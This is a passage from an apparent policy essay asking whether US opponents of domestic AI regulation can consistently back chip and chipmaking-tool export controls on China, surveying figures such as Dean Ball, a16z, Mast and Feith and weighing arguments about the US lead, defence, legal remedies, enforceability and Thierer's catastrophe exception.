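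The White House argued in the third pillar that advanced computing power gives a country economic strength and new military capabilities, so the United States should deny it to adversaries. The Commerce Department would explore location checks on chips, work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting them, and carry out more checks on buyers in risky countries, especially where BIS had no officer.

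The White House wanted new export controls on chipmaking tools' subsystems, many of which neither the United States nor its allies restricted. It expected allies to copy American controls and not to sell China what American companies could not. If allies made those sales anyway, the White House wanted to use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against them.

The Action Plan is good evidence that the administration held both positions in July 2025. But it covers how to enforce limits on chips, without saying where the limits should be. In the same month, the administration promised to license the H20 chip for China. An official could support everything in the plan and also want to sell China faster chips, as long as the sales were legal and no one smuggled the chips that were still restricted. The White House did clearly ask for more restrictions on chipmaking tools than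 existed at the time.

### Dean Ball and tools before chips

Dean Ball seems to hold both positions. He opposed SB 1047 and later helped draft the Action Plan as an adviser in the White House science office, before joining the Foundation for American Innovation. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025, Ball (2025) made narrower points about chipmaking equipment. Speaking in a personal capacity, he praised Trump's success in 2019 in keeping ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China and argued that large gaps in the later controls on chipmaking tools had helped Chinese manufacturers advance.

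One gap involved ASML's older immersion machines. The Dutch government let certain Chinese companies buy models such as the NXT:1980i to make "legacy" chips, the older kinds found in cars and appliances. Once the machines were in China, Ball said, companies stockpiled them or moved them to advanced production lines. He told the subcommittee that all of Huawei's chips and all of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, depended on ASML's immersion machines.

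Differences between allies created another gap. American controls largely prevented Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from selling certain tools to Chinese companies, while Tokyo Electron could sell tools that did the same job. As a result, Tokyo Electron and other foreign suppliers had seen their sales in China jump. American companies lost revenue and China got the equipment anyway, which Ball called "the worst of both worlds". Chinese companies could also buy many specialised components, including some for extreme-ultraviolet machines, and try to build their own tools.

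Ball wanted Washington to close these gaps through diplomacy and, if that did not work soon, through the foreign direct product rule. The sponsors of the Match Act later proposed much the same sequence. Ball also raised the possibility of keeping China from dominating even legacy chips, because China's restrictions on rare earths had shown how it could use control of a cheap but essential product. He left that question to the subcommittee.

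Ball took no side on controls on the chips themselves. He acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about them but said "that is not my focus today". He later warned that chip controls threatened to deprive Nvidia and AMD of the worldwide community of software developers on which their lead depends, but he did not say whether the controls were worth that risk. He did not discuss domestic AI rules at all. His testimony therefore supports stricter controls on tools, but it can't be cited as support for stricter controls on chips.

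His emphasis on tools has a practical basis, even if it also avoids an awkward subject. A shipment of chips gives China a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can make chips for years. If Chinese factories learn to produce good AI chips in quantity, American limits on chip sales will matter much less. People who want to sell chips to China also have a reason to restrict the tools, because China has to keep buying from Nvidia if it cannot make its own chips. Ball told the subcommittee that senior officials, including Sacks, had recognised the threat to American companies' lead in AI chips. Restrictions on tools may therefore have wider support than restrictions on chips.

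### Andreessen Horowitz and the people who do not say

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has campaigned hard against rules on model development. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, explained its views in a September 2025 podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. Their slogan was to regulate harmful use, not development. They meant that prosecutors and agencies should act when someone uses AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. They wanted Congress to govern model development and override state laws on it, and states to police harmful conduct within their borders.

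McCune also argued that AI licensing would hurt the United States in its competition with China. He compared it with nuclear regulation, under which he said the country had built two or three new power plants in fifty years. If America did the same to AI, he predicted, "We lose to China." These remarks don't show that a16z wants strict chip controls.

But when the host asked about export controls, McCune gave a much less definite answer. He said many people had harshly criticized the diffusion rule as too restrictive, without quite saying that a16z had. He said the firm had spent most of its time on the regulation of models and their use, not on "the export control piece". The export controls that worried him were those on models. People in any country can download an open model, so a ban on exporting one could in practice stop a developer from publishing it. For the same reason, he supported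 limits on American investment in Chinese companies in principle but feared that badly drafted limits might also restrict open models.

McCune did not want the Chinese military to have powerful American technology. He also warned that the more America locked down its products, the more of the market Chinese companies would take. These remarks suggest he was leaning towards caution about export controls, but in them he did not say whether Nvidia should be able to sell H200 chips to China.

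The firm's March 2025 submission to the White House does not clarify its position on chip export controls. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, introduced it as a "competitiveness agenda" that would keep the United States in the lead. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* summarises the firm's requests on federal leadership on AI rules, copyright, education and open models, but lists none on chips. The same article reports that Anthropic asked for wider export controls on computing hardware and for government methods of vetting AI systems for national security risks. Thousands of people and organisations sent comments, and American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* counts export controls among the five main themes.

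It is equally unclear where other specialists in domestic technology policy stand on chip export controls. In May 2026 Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a patchwork of state laws could damage American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Analysts from TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute discussed preemption at the same event. The speakers' reported remarks were about state law and did not mention chips. Counting such people as supporters of both positions because they oppose state AI laws and mention global competition would inflate the number considerably.

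### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Members of Congress have had to take sides more often. In January 2025, just before the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell warned it against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China. The leaders of the House committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the rule. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) presented the disagreement as a dispute between two bipartisan alliances.

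Six months later Cruz was the main Senate advocate of the moratorium on state AI laws and Cantwell was one of its leading opponents, so their agreement about chips did not predict their views on domestic rules. Cruz favors deregulation and opposed the diffusion rule, a major chip control. But that rule covered almost the whole world, and someone could reject it while still wanting to keep chips from China. The Trump administration took roughly that position when it dropped the rule.

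In January 2026, shortly after Trump agreed to the H200 sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, sponsored the bill, and fifteen other Republicans had signed on. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, chips above one threshold would need a licence, and chips above a higher threshold could not go to countries of concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, expected this to block Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years.

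Congress could also stop a licence by passing a joint resolution, a procedure Mast compared to the one for foreign arms sales. The president could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to block a sale he wanted. Mast wanted Congress to have a say because he thought the chips would affect future wars. He said that if they were only for Xbox games, Nvidia's Jensen Huang could sell as many as he liked and Congress would have no business interfering.

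Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick cast the two votes against the bill and did not explain them during the meeting. Republican Darrell Issa voted present. He complained that the bill turned members into regulators and added, "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted the congressional review moved to the start of the licensing process so that it would not delay production. Issa was unusual in applying the standard argument for light-touch regulation to a chip control, and even he wanted to revise the bill rather than defeat it.

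Republicans were not willing to go as far as the lopsided vote suggests. They voted to restrict future sales but not to condemn the H200 sales to China that Trump had just approved. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, proposed adding a statement that those sales endangered national security, and the committee rejected it along party lines.

Outside the committee, Sacks and Mast argued publicly about the bill. The week before the vote, Sacks shared a post on X claiming that the bill would tie Trump's hands and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it, and added, "Correct." Mast replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite." Sacks had already written in September 2025 that "China is not desperate for our chips", according to a report carried by Webull.

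The activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage", Newsmax reported, because a Democratic House might use it to approve sales that Trump was blocking. Mast dismissed this as Nvidia's talking points, and Loomer misdescribed the bill, which would let Congress block licences but not grant them. Still, her attack shows that a Republican could oppose the bill in the name of being tough on China, so opposition to a particular chip bill is weak evidence that someone wants looser controls.

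In November 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus" for it in Congress, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. Part of this support came from anger at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after pressure from Trump and Vance. Lau and colleagues report that his return added momentum to the chip bills. Some Republicans still opposed the bills, including the former congressman Todd Tiahrt, who urged Congress to leave all three out of the defence bill in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

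### Matching the chip bills with preemption

If the combination is common, the Republicans behind the chip bills should also want to override state AI laws. Four of them stand out. In the House, Mast wrote the AI Overwatch Act and Bill Huizenga co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. In the Senate, Jim Banks co-sponsored the AI Overwatch Act and the GAIN AI Act, and Pete Ricketts sponsored the Match Act and the SAFE Chips Act, which would lock in existing export limits for more than two years. Their Democratic partners were Bill Foster, Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons.

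Four other Republicans were prominent in the push for preemption in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte released a draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models but not the use of AI, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* names Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin as supporters of the draft, which would have overridden certain state laws for three years. The same article reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a narrower deal that tied preemption to online safety rules for children.

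No one appears in both groups of four, but this is limited evidence about how many members hold both positions. Export bills go mainly through the foreign affairs and banking committees, while AI rules go mainly through the commerce committees, so different members would lead on each issue even if everyone agreed. The two groups also leave out most co-sponsors, including the fifteen other Republicans on Mast's bill.

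It is also hard to tell from votes who holds both positions. Mast and Huizenga both voted for the 2025 budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, but nearly every House Republican did, and the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Banks and Ricketts voted to remove the moratorium in the Senate, but so did every other senator except Thom Tillis, including Cruz, who had been its chief advocate. Cruz's vote clearly doesn't reflect his position on preemption, and Mast's may not either.

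The vote on the 2026 defence bill is no better as evidence, because members never had to choose. According to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025), negotiators had already removed both preemption and the GAIN AI Act. Positions also change. Blackburn led the effort to strike the moratorium in July 2025, and a year later she was negotiating a preemption deal.

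Johnson is the clearest example of a congressional leader who holds both views. He defended the moratorium in June 2025, when some members of his party objected to it, and endorsed chip limits in November 2026.

| Person or body | Dates | New AI rules at home | Controls on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | June 2025, November 2026 | Against state rules | Stricter on chips |
| White House, in the Action Plan | July 2025 | Against | Stricter enforcement on chips; new controls on tools |
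| JD Vance | February 2025 | Against "excessive" rules | For protecting chips, without saying which sales to stop |
| Dean Ball | 2024, November 2025 | Against SB 1047 | Stricter on tools; no position on chips |
| a16z | September 2025 | Against rules on development | No position on chips; against controls that catch open models |
| Ted Cruz | January to July 2025 | Against state rules | Against the diffusion rule; unclear on China alone |
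| David Sacks | September 2025 to January 2026 | Against state rules | Looser on chips |
| Mast, Huizenga, Banks and Ricketts | 2025 and 2026 | Unclear | Stricter |
| Anthropic | 2025 | For some | Stricter on chips |

Seven of those listed oppose new domestic rules, but only Johnson also plainly endorses tighter limits on chips. The White House and Vance come close. The list is a small selection of prominent people, so it can't show what percentage hold both positions. It does show that the combination has powerful supporters and was official policy for at least part of 2025. It is fair to say that many Republican politicians hold both positions if most of the party's chip hawks share Johnson's view of state AI laws, which is plausible but unproven. Saying the same of the think tanks and investors who do much of the arguing against AI rules would be a guess.

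People who resist chip controls may be a minority of the deregulatory camp, but the president listened to them for much of 2025 and 2026. Only three Republicans on the House committee declined to support Mast's bill, yet opponents of strict controls had enough influence in the White House to get the H200 approved.

### What voters think

Public opinion is harder to determine. An NBC exit poll in November 2026 found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills could say yes without having any opinion on safety rules. The question also did not cover chip exports.

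Separate polls on the two policies would not show how many people hold both positions. If 60 percent of voters opposed new AI rules and 70 percent supported keeping advanced chips from China, the share who held both views could be as low as 30 percent, or as high as 60 percent if every opponent of the rules also favoured the controls. Narrowing that range would require a poll that put both questions to the same people and reported how their answers overlapped. The wording of the questions would also matter, since a voter who wants to keep chips from the Chinese army may still think American companies should be free to sell them to Chinese hospitals.

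## The arguments for restricting China while leaving domestic AI free

### Andreessen and the fear of Chinese dominance

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, gave the best-known version of the China argument against AI regulation in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as a machine no more likely to come alive than a toaster, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*. He argued that technology executives who warn of catastrophe stand to profit from regulation, because it would create a cartel of approved vendors protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. He wanted both large and small companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they could.

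In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen called AI "a software application like any other" and said that engineers should build it, test it, find out what the risks are and then work out how to contain them. He said people had treated every earlier technology this way, and that the world would now be much worse if they had applied the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the inventor, to fire or microchips.

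Near the end of the essay, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). He closed by calling on companies, scientists and governments to make American and Western AI dominant, repeating Ronald Reagan's words about the Cold War, "We win, they lose" (Guzman, 2023). American officials now say similar things. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

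A month after the essay came out, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two quite different conversations with the same official in Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). He said the official would dislike American technology companies and want to damage them, but would want them to succeed once China came up. Andreessen thought the conversation about China was more important because Chinese leaders saw AI as a way to control their own population and were offering surveillance systems to other governments.

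His story is evidence that the argument persuades people, not that it is right. American companies had been using it for years. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition could put America behind China, and that a website funded by a16z warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Facebook and a16z both had a commercial interest in making the argument, though they may also have believed it.

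Andreessen's remedy was for America to build AI faster and use it everywhere. *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly* (Shin, 2023) summarises his position as a call to integrate AI into American society as urgently as possible. Andreessen didn't ask the government to stop China from buying American chips. Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, made the same argument in April 2025. He says in Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025) that American companies should concentrate on growth and that people everywhere will choose American AI if it is the best, much as Indians chose WhatsApp.

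David Sacks accepts all of this but still wants Nvidia to sell chips to China, because he thinks America wins if the world runs on its technology. Supporters of chip controls therefore need more than fear of China to justify them. They need, for example, a reason to think that the chips help China more than the sales help America, or that a government may restrict trade with a rival in ways it may not restrict research at home. They make four main arguments of this kind.

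### Staying ahead

For someone whose goal is to stay ahead of China, a policy is good if it widens the gap between what the two countries can do:

lead = US capability − Chinese capability

Rules that slow American developers lower US capability, while export controls lower China's by depriving its developers of chips. Field, a policy fellow at the Pinsker Centre, a British foreign policy think tank, recommends that Congress both avoid regulation that hinders progress and keep vital US technology out of China.

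Suppose that US capability is 100 on some scale and Chinese capability is 70. A domestic rule costs American developers 5 points, and a chip control costs Chinese developers 15. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Policy | US capability | Chinese capability | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Domestic rule only | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| Chip control only | 100 | 55 | 45 |
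| Both | 95 | 55 | 40 |

The United States gains its largest lead over China by restricting chip exports without regulating AI at home. An advocate who opposes SB 1047 and supports export controls is therefore consistent, because they judge both policies by their effect on that lead.

David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute who served in both Trump administrations, gave the Senate Banking Committee a detailed case for export controls on AI chips in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) acknowledges that China has excellent engineers, abundant energy and a government willing to spend heavily, but he expects compute to decide the AI contest between China and the United States.

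Feith told the senators that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as much. He added that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly complained about a shortage of advanced chips. These figures measure the gap but don't establish how much of it the controls caused.

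Feith also argued that America would lose more than it earned from chip sales. Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell those services abroad in competition with American companies. A high market share for Nvidia in China could therefore reduce the market share of American AI as a whole.

The example in the table also shows a weakness in the argument. With both policies in place, the lead is 40, which is higher than with neither. A country can therefore adopt both and still increase its lead, as long as the domestic rule reduces the lead by less than the chip control increases it.

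Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates how much AI safety rules and chip sales to China would each reduce America's lead in computing power. The post, which supports safety rules, considers laws that require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. It first put the cost of such testing at about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a model, then raised the estimate to 1 percent after people at AI companies mentioned staffing, complexity and delay. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 percent. If America has ten times as much computing power as China, a 2 percent cost would reduce its advantage to about 9.8 times. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two times, based on the Institute for Progress's projections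 for 2026.

If those estimates are roughly right, relative advantage is a strong argument for chip controls but a weak one against safety testing. A light-touch advocate can reply that the 1 percent is one blogger's guess, that each successful demand for regulation leads to another, and that a company waiting six months for an auditor loses more than the auditor's fee. These doubts are reasonable, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a testing rule to matter as much as the chip sales.

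The argument for light regulation is stronger when it is made against rules on how businesses use AI. Astral Codex Ten concedes this about Colorado's 2024 law, which it expects to frighten small businesses and non-profits away from AI altogether. China is counting on widespread use to make up for weaker models. According to Brookings, Chinese companies release open models that developers anywhere can download free and adapt, while most of the best American models are available only for a fee. If the lead that matters is in using AI in factories, hospitals and drones, a rule that discourages American hospitals from using it could do real damage, and having more chips might not make up for that.

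People also disagree about what a lead in models is worth. Transformer reports that some of Biden's officials believed the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain lasting dominance. On that view, even a lead of a few months could be decisive. But China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, and China's economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. If that comparison is right, a short lead would matter less, since no country won a permanent advantage by having electricity a year early. Feith's argument doesn't depend on AGI. He pointed to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attacks on airfields deep inside Russia as signs of how much AI could already matter in war.

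The lead formula fails altogether for harms that depend on how capable American systems are, regardless of what China can do. For example, an AI system running part of the electricity grid could make a mistake and cut off power to Ohio. In the table, the chip control raises the lead from 30 to 45 but leaves US capability at 100, so the danger to Ohio stays the same.

Feith's own example of a dangerous system was an American one, Anthropic's Mythos. He called it a warning of how powerful AI might become at cyberattacks, and predicted similar moments in biology. Keeping chips from China may delay a Chinese equivalent, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing Mythos or an American successor. Superior technology also doesn't protect a country from its own mistakes. Drexel, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, cites NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread out of control and eventually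 hit Russia too.

Beall (2025) applied the point to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, in testimony to the House committee on China. He wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but said a race to superintelligence could only be "survived". He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and suggested narrow talks with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if each side could verify what the other was doing.

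An advocate of the lead argument can answer that a lead gives American companies time to fix safety problems. If Chinese developers are two years behind, an American company that finds a dangerous flaw can spend three months fixing it and still be in first place. This is a good reason to want a lead, which supports chip controls. But it is also a reason to think that America could adopt some domestic safety rules and stay ahead, which weakens the case against regulation.

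### Defence as the business of government

People who want a small government usually still want it to defend the country. In the classical liberal tradition, the state protects its citizens from foreign attack, keeps order and enforces contracts, and otherwise leaves them alone. Adam Smith advocated free trade but supported the Navigation Acts, which shut Dutch and other foreign ships out of much of England's commerce, because he thought defence more important than wealth. On this view, the government's job includes keeping advanced chips from a military rival but not inspecting a developer's AI model before release.

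Feith argued that export controls were consistent with light-touch regulation at home because Americans had never understood free enterprise to include selling their most sensitive technology to hostile powers. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he added. On the domestic side, a16z complains in an essay that some policymakers treat people who build new technology as "a risk to contain rather than a force to empower".

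Rockets are an easy case for export controls, because a rocket that can reach orbit can usually be turned into a missile. AI chips have many more civilian uses, and in that respect they are more like machine tools. But there is a long precedent for treating general-purpose computing equipment as a matter of defence, and on balance the history supports Feith. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers, which also had plenty of civilian uses. America did sell some machine tools to the Soviet Union, including precision grinders for miniature ball bearings, which the Nixon administration allowed an American company to export in 1972. Critics later called that sale a mistake and argued that the grinders had made Soviet missiles more accurate.

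A more serious difficulty is that national defence has also been used to justify restrictions on Americans. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an American to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, even if the inventor used only private money. Thousands of these orders are in force. If defence can justify such an order, it can presumably justify requiring an American AI developer to test whether a model could help terrorists make a virus. The line between defending the country and supervising its inventors then depends on what the invention can do, which is what domestic regulators want to find out.

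Protecting citizens from one another is also a core duty of even a minimal state. Waller, in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, praises Trump for cutting red tape and says policymakers must prevent China from winning the AI race. In the same passage, he says they have a duty to mitigate the negative consequences of AI development. He doesn't explain how they could mitigate those consequences without new rules.

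Light-touch advocates can reply that the state already protects citizens from one another, mostly by punishing people who cause harm. Some people use kitchen knives to stab others, but the state prosecutes the attackers rather than requiring a license to buy a knife. A government that took the same approach to AI would still be performing its core duties.

That reply explains why a limited state might prefer punishment to permits, but not why it would require permits for chip exports. The United States could wait for China to misuse the chips and then punish it, just as it punishes murderers only after they kill. To justify acting earlier, supporters of the controls have to show that punishment works badly against a foreign government.

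Supporters also differ over how far the government's duty of defence justifies regulating American business. Feith wants the Commerce Department to keep Chinese power inverters, transformers and servers out of American data centres, because a hostile government might tamper with them. This would impose a new requirement on companies that build AI infrastructure at home. He regards it as a security measure, and many light-touch advocates would probably agree, but it would still impose costs on companies that had to replace their transformers.

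### Nobody can sue Beijing

When an American company releases a harmful product, the people harmed can sue, prosecutors can demand the company's emails, and a court can seize its assets. Permissionless innovation depends on this legal accountability. Its supporters can tolerate early mistakes because the company responsible has to pay, and because other companies see this and become more careful.

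Lawsuits don't work well against the Chinese government. Foreign states have broad immunity in American courts, and a plaintiff who gets past that immunity still has to collect the damages. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China had taken no part in the case and refused to accept the judgment. If the Chinese army used American chips to design a weapon, no court could make it give back what it had learned, so the U.S. government has to act before the chips are sold.

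Feith gave the committee a good example of the problem, though he didn't put the argument in these legal terms. American officials had spent about twenty years failing to stop China from stealing intellectual property through cyberattacks. He feared a repeat with distillation, in which a company asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House had described the practice in an April 2026 memo but had so far done little else about it.

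Supporters also think Chinese and American misuse would differ in kind. The Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, a response to remarks by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argues that it matters who has the tool and describes China as the most technologically advanced police state in history. Feith similarly argued that American officials who use AI to watch citizens have to deal with elections, courts and a free press, while Chinese officials face much weaker restraints.

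One objection is that most Chinese customers for AI chips are companies, which America can punish. Alibaba and ByteDance do business around the world and have assets outside China. BIS can put them on the Entity List, and the Treasury can freeze their money. The threat of these penalties might be enough to stop Alibaba from passing chips to the Chinese army.

Recent events suggest that such threats are weaker than they look. Feith notes that the administration shelved its 2025 rule on companies half owned by listed ones after Beijing threatened retaliation. Few American companies could get a penalty lifted by threatening the country's economy. A 2017 law also requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work, so a company such as Alibaba could keep a promise only if Beijing allowed it to.

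The argument is weaker for domestic harms that lawsuits are equally unable to remedy. A start-up with $20 million can't pay for $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and no payment compensates people who have died. If someone uses an open model to make a weapon, investigators may never identify them. Anyone who supports chip controls because there is no remedy after the fact has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't justify some prior checks on domestic models.

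One answer is that such cases are rare and the law has other ways to deal with them. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, for example, as states do with drivers, so that a developer would need an insurer's approval instead of a regulator's. But an insurance requirement is also a new duty that a company must meet before it can operate, so a strict light-touch advocate would have to reject it too. Another answer is that China's intentions are hostile, while most American developers want to avoid disasters. This makes a deliberate attack from China more likely than one from Google, but accidents don't depend on intentions. It is a separate question whether the danger from China is severe and irreversible enough to justify prior restraint under the camp's own doctrine.

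### Chips are easier to stop than code

One argument is that officials can control chips more easily than software. Only a few factories in the world can make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a rack of 72 weighs more than a tonne, has to be shipped, and needs a large supply of electricity. A person can copy a file of model weights in hours and send it anywhere. On this view, officials should restrict chips and shouldn't burden American programmers with rules that foreigners and criminals will ignore.

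The argument is stronger still for the machines that make chips. ASML ships only a few dozen of its extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, and diplomats had only one company and one government to deal with. In his opening statement to Congress in November 2025, reproduced in *Artifacts of a Busy Week*, Ball said that many people regard the controls on these machines as the most important obstacle to China's production of leading-edge chips.

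Almost every other part of the supply chain is harder to control. As Ball pointed out, ASML's older immersion machines can make both 28-nanometre chips, which the controls don't cover, and 7-nanometre chips, which they do. Even if officials know how many of these machines a factory has, they may not know which chips it will make with them next year.

Once chips leave the factory, they become harder to count and trace. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Malaysia.

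Chinese companies can also use American technology without importing any chips. They rent computing power in foreign data centres, and Feith told the committee in June 2026 that officials had known about this loophole for years without closing it. They also distil American models, which gives them some of the benefit of chips that an American company bought. Feith asked Congress to pass six bills, which suggests that control over a few factories is not enough. Four of the bills separately address direct chip sales, smuggling, cloud rental and chipmaking tools, and a fifth addresses distillation.

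Supporters can fairly reply that export controls can work without stopping every chip. Smugglers charge more than Nvidia and can't offer a warranty, and their customers can't plan a huge data centre around deliveries that may never arrive. Even the highest estimate of smuggled chips is small compared with the 6.89 million more powerful chips that Feith expected America to produce in 2026. A Chinese company that has copied an American model still needs chips to run it for millions of users, so imperfect controls on chips may restrict China more than strict rules on model files would.

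Chips inside the United States are at least as easy to find as those in Malaysia. The largest training runs take place in data centres whose owners are well known, and American inspectors could easily visit them. This is why SB 1047 and Biden's 2023 order set thresholds based on compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that safety advocates want tags that show where chips are and how people use them, partly to monitor any future agreement to pause AI development. Much the same technology could do the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require.

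Light-touch advocates can point out that regulators can't judge whether a model is safe by counting chips, and safety is the purpose of most domestic rules. This does make domestic regulation harder to do well, but an agency could still identify the largest developers and ask them for their test results. Practicality explains why someone who wants to slow China down would start with chips. It is a much weaker reason to leave the biggest American developers alone, because they depend on the same chips and American law can easily reach them.

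## Whether rivalry with China works as an unstated catastrophic-risk exception

Permissionless innovation makes an exception for catastrophic risks, where it allows prior restraint. A light-touch advocate who supports chip controls may therefore be applying the same rule at home and abroad, if they think Chinese access to advanced chips falls under that exception. Vance, Feith and the White House did not make their case in those terms, so this reading is an inference. It can be checked against Thierer's conditions for precaution and against what officials and their critics did when Nvidia had a chance to sell to China.

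### When Thierer allows precaution

Most of Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) attacks the precautionary principle, but he briefly concedes that American law sometimes restricts a technology in advance, when the potential harm is "extreme in character and poses a direct threat to physical well-being". He calls these exceptions extremely rare and says they mostly involve health and safety measures against catastrophe.

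The 2016 edition of *Permissionless Innovation* has a new section on when precaution makes sense, which Thierer added because readers asked him about this more than about anything else. He says there that the doctrine is not absolutist, and that anyone who wants a restriction has to make the case for it and rigorously compare its benefits and costs. In an interview with Jared Meyer, published by the Manhattan Institute, Thierer gave a new drug as an example of an invention that might do serious harm.

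His position amounts to five conditions. The harm should be probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic:

- He asks for clear evidence of actual harm and rejects arguments of the form "it could happen", so the harm has to be probable.
- He wants the law to deal with injuries and losses, and gives little weight to unease, so it has to be tangible.
- He objects to solving problems that have not developed yet, so it has to be immediate.
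- He trusts people to learn by trial and error, which works only if they can recover from the errors. Precaution therefore makes most sense when the harm is irreversible.
- Most new technologies do some damage, and he expects people to adapt to it, so only a catastrophe justifies stopping one in advance.

Thierer has long written for the blog Technology Liberation Front. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published there, takes the same position on AI and objects to a default that requires developers to disprove "theoretical harms".

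Thierer sorts responses to risk into prohibition, anticipatory regulation, resilience and adaptation. He puts licences and permits under anticipatory regulation, so an export licence is a precautionary measure by his classification. But his book is about inventors and consumers in a free society, and the remedies he prefers, such as lawsuits, education and social pressure, have little effect on a foreign army. If the chip controls don't meet his conditions for the catastrophe exception, they may still be good policy, but their supporters would need a different justification.

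### Chips measured against the five conditions

Supporters of export controls worry about at least two harms. China's army could use AI to fight better, perhaps in a war over Taiwan, or China could be the first to build superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries permanently. The evidence for the military worry is much stronger.

Some advanced chips sold to China would very likely help its armed forces, since Chinese policy blurs the line between civilian and military work and companies must assist state intelligence. A catastrophe is less likely because it requires several more steps. Nobody has good estimates for these steps, but as an invented example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the armed forces get to use the chips, a 20 percent chance of a war while the chips are still useful, and a 10 percent chance that the extra computing power changes the war's outcome.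 The combined risk would be 1.8 percent.

A 2 percent risk of losing a major war would justify a lot of caution, but Thierer warns against this sort of reasoning. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who pointed out that people can make ordinary conditions look disastrous by stringing together enough unlikely events. Light-touch critics called it speculation when supporters of SB 1047 also multiplied guesses, worrying that a model might help a terrorist make a virus.

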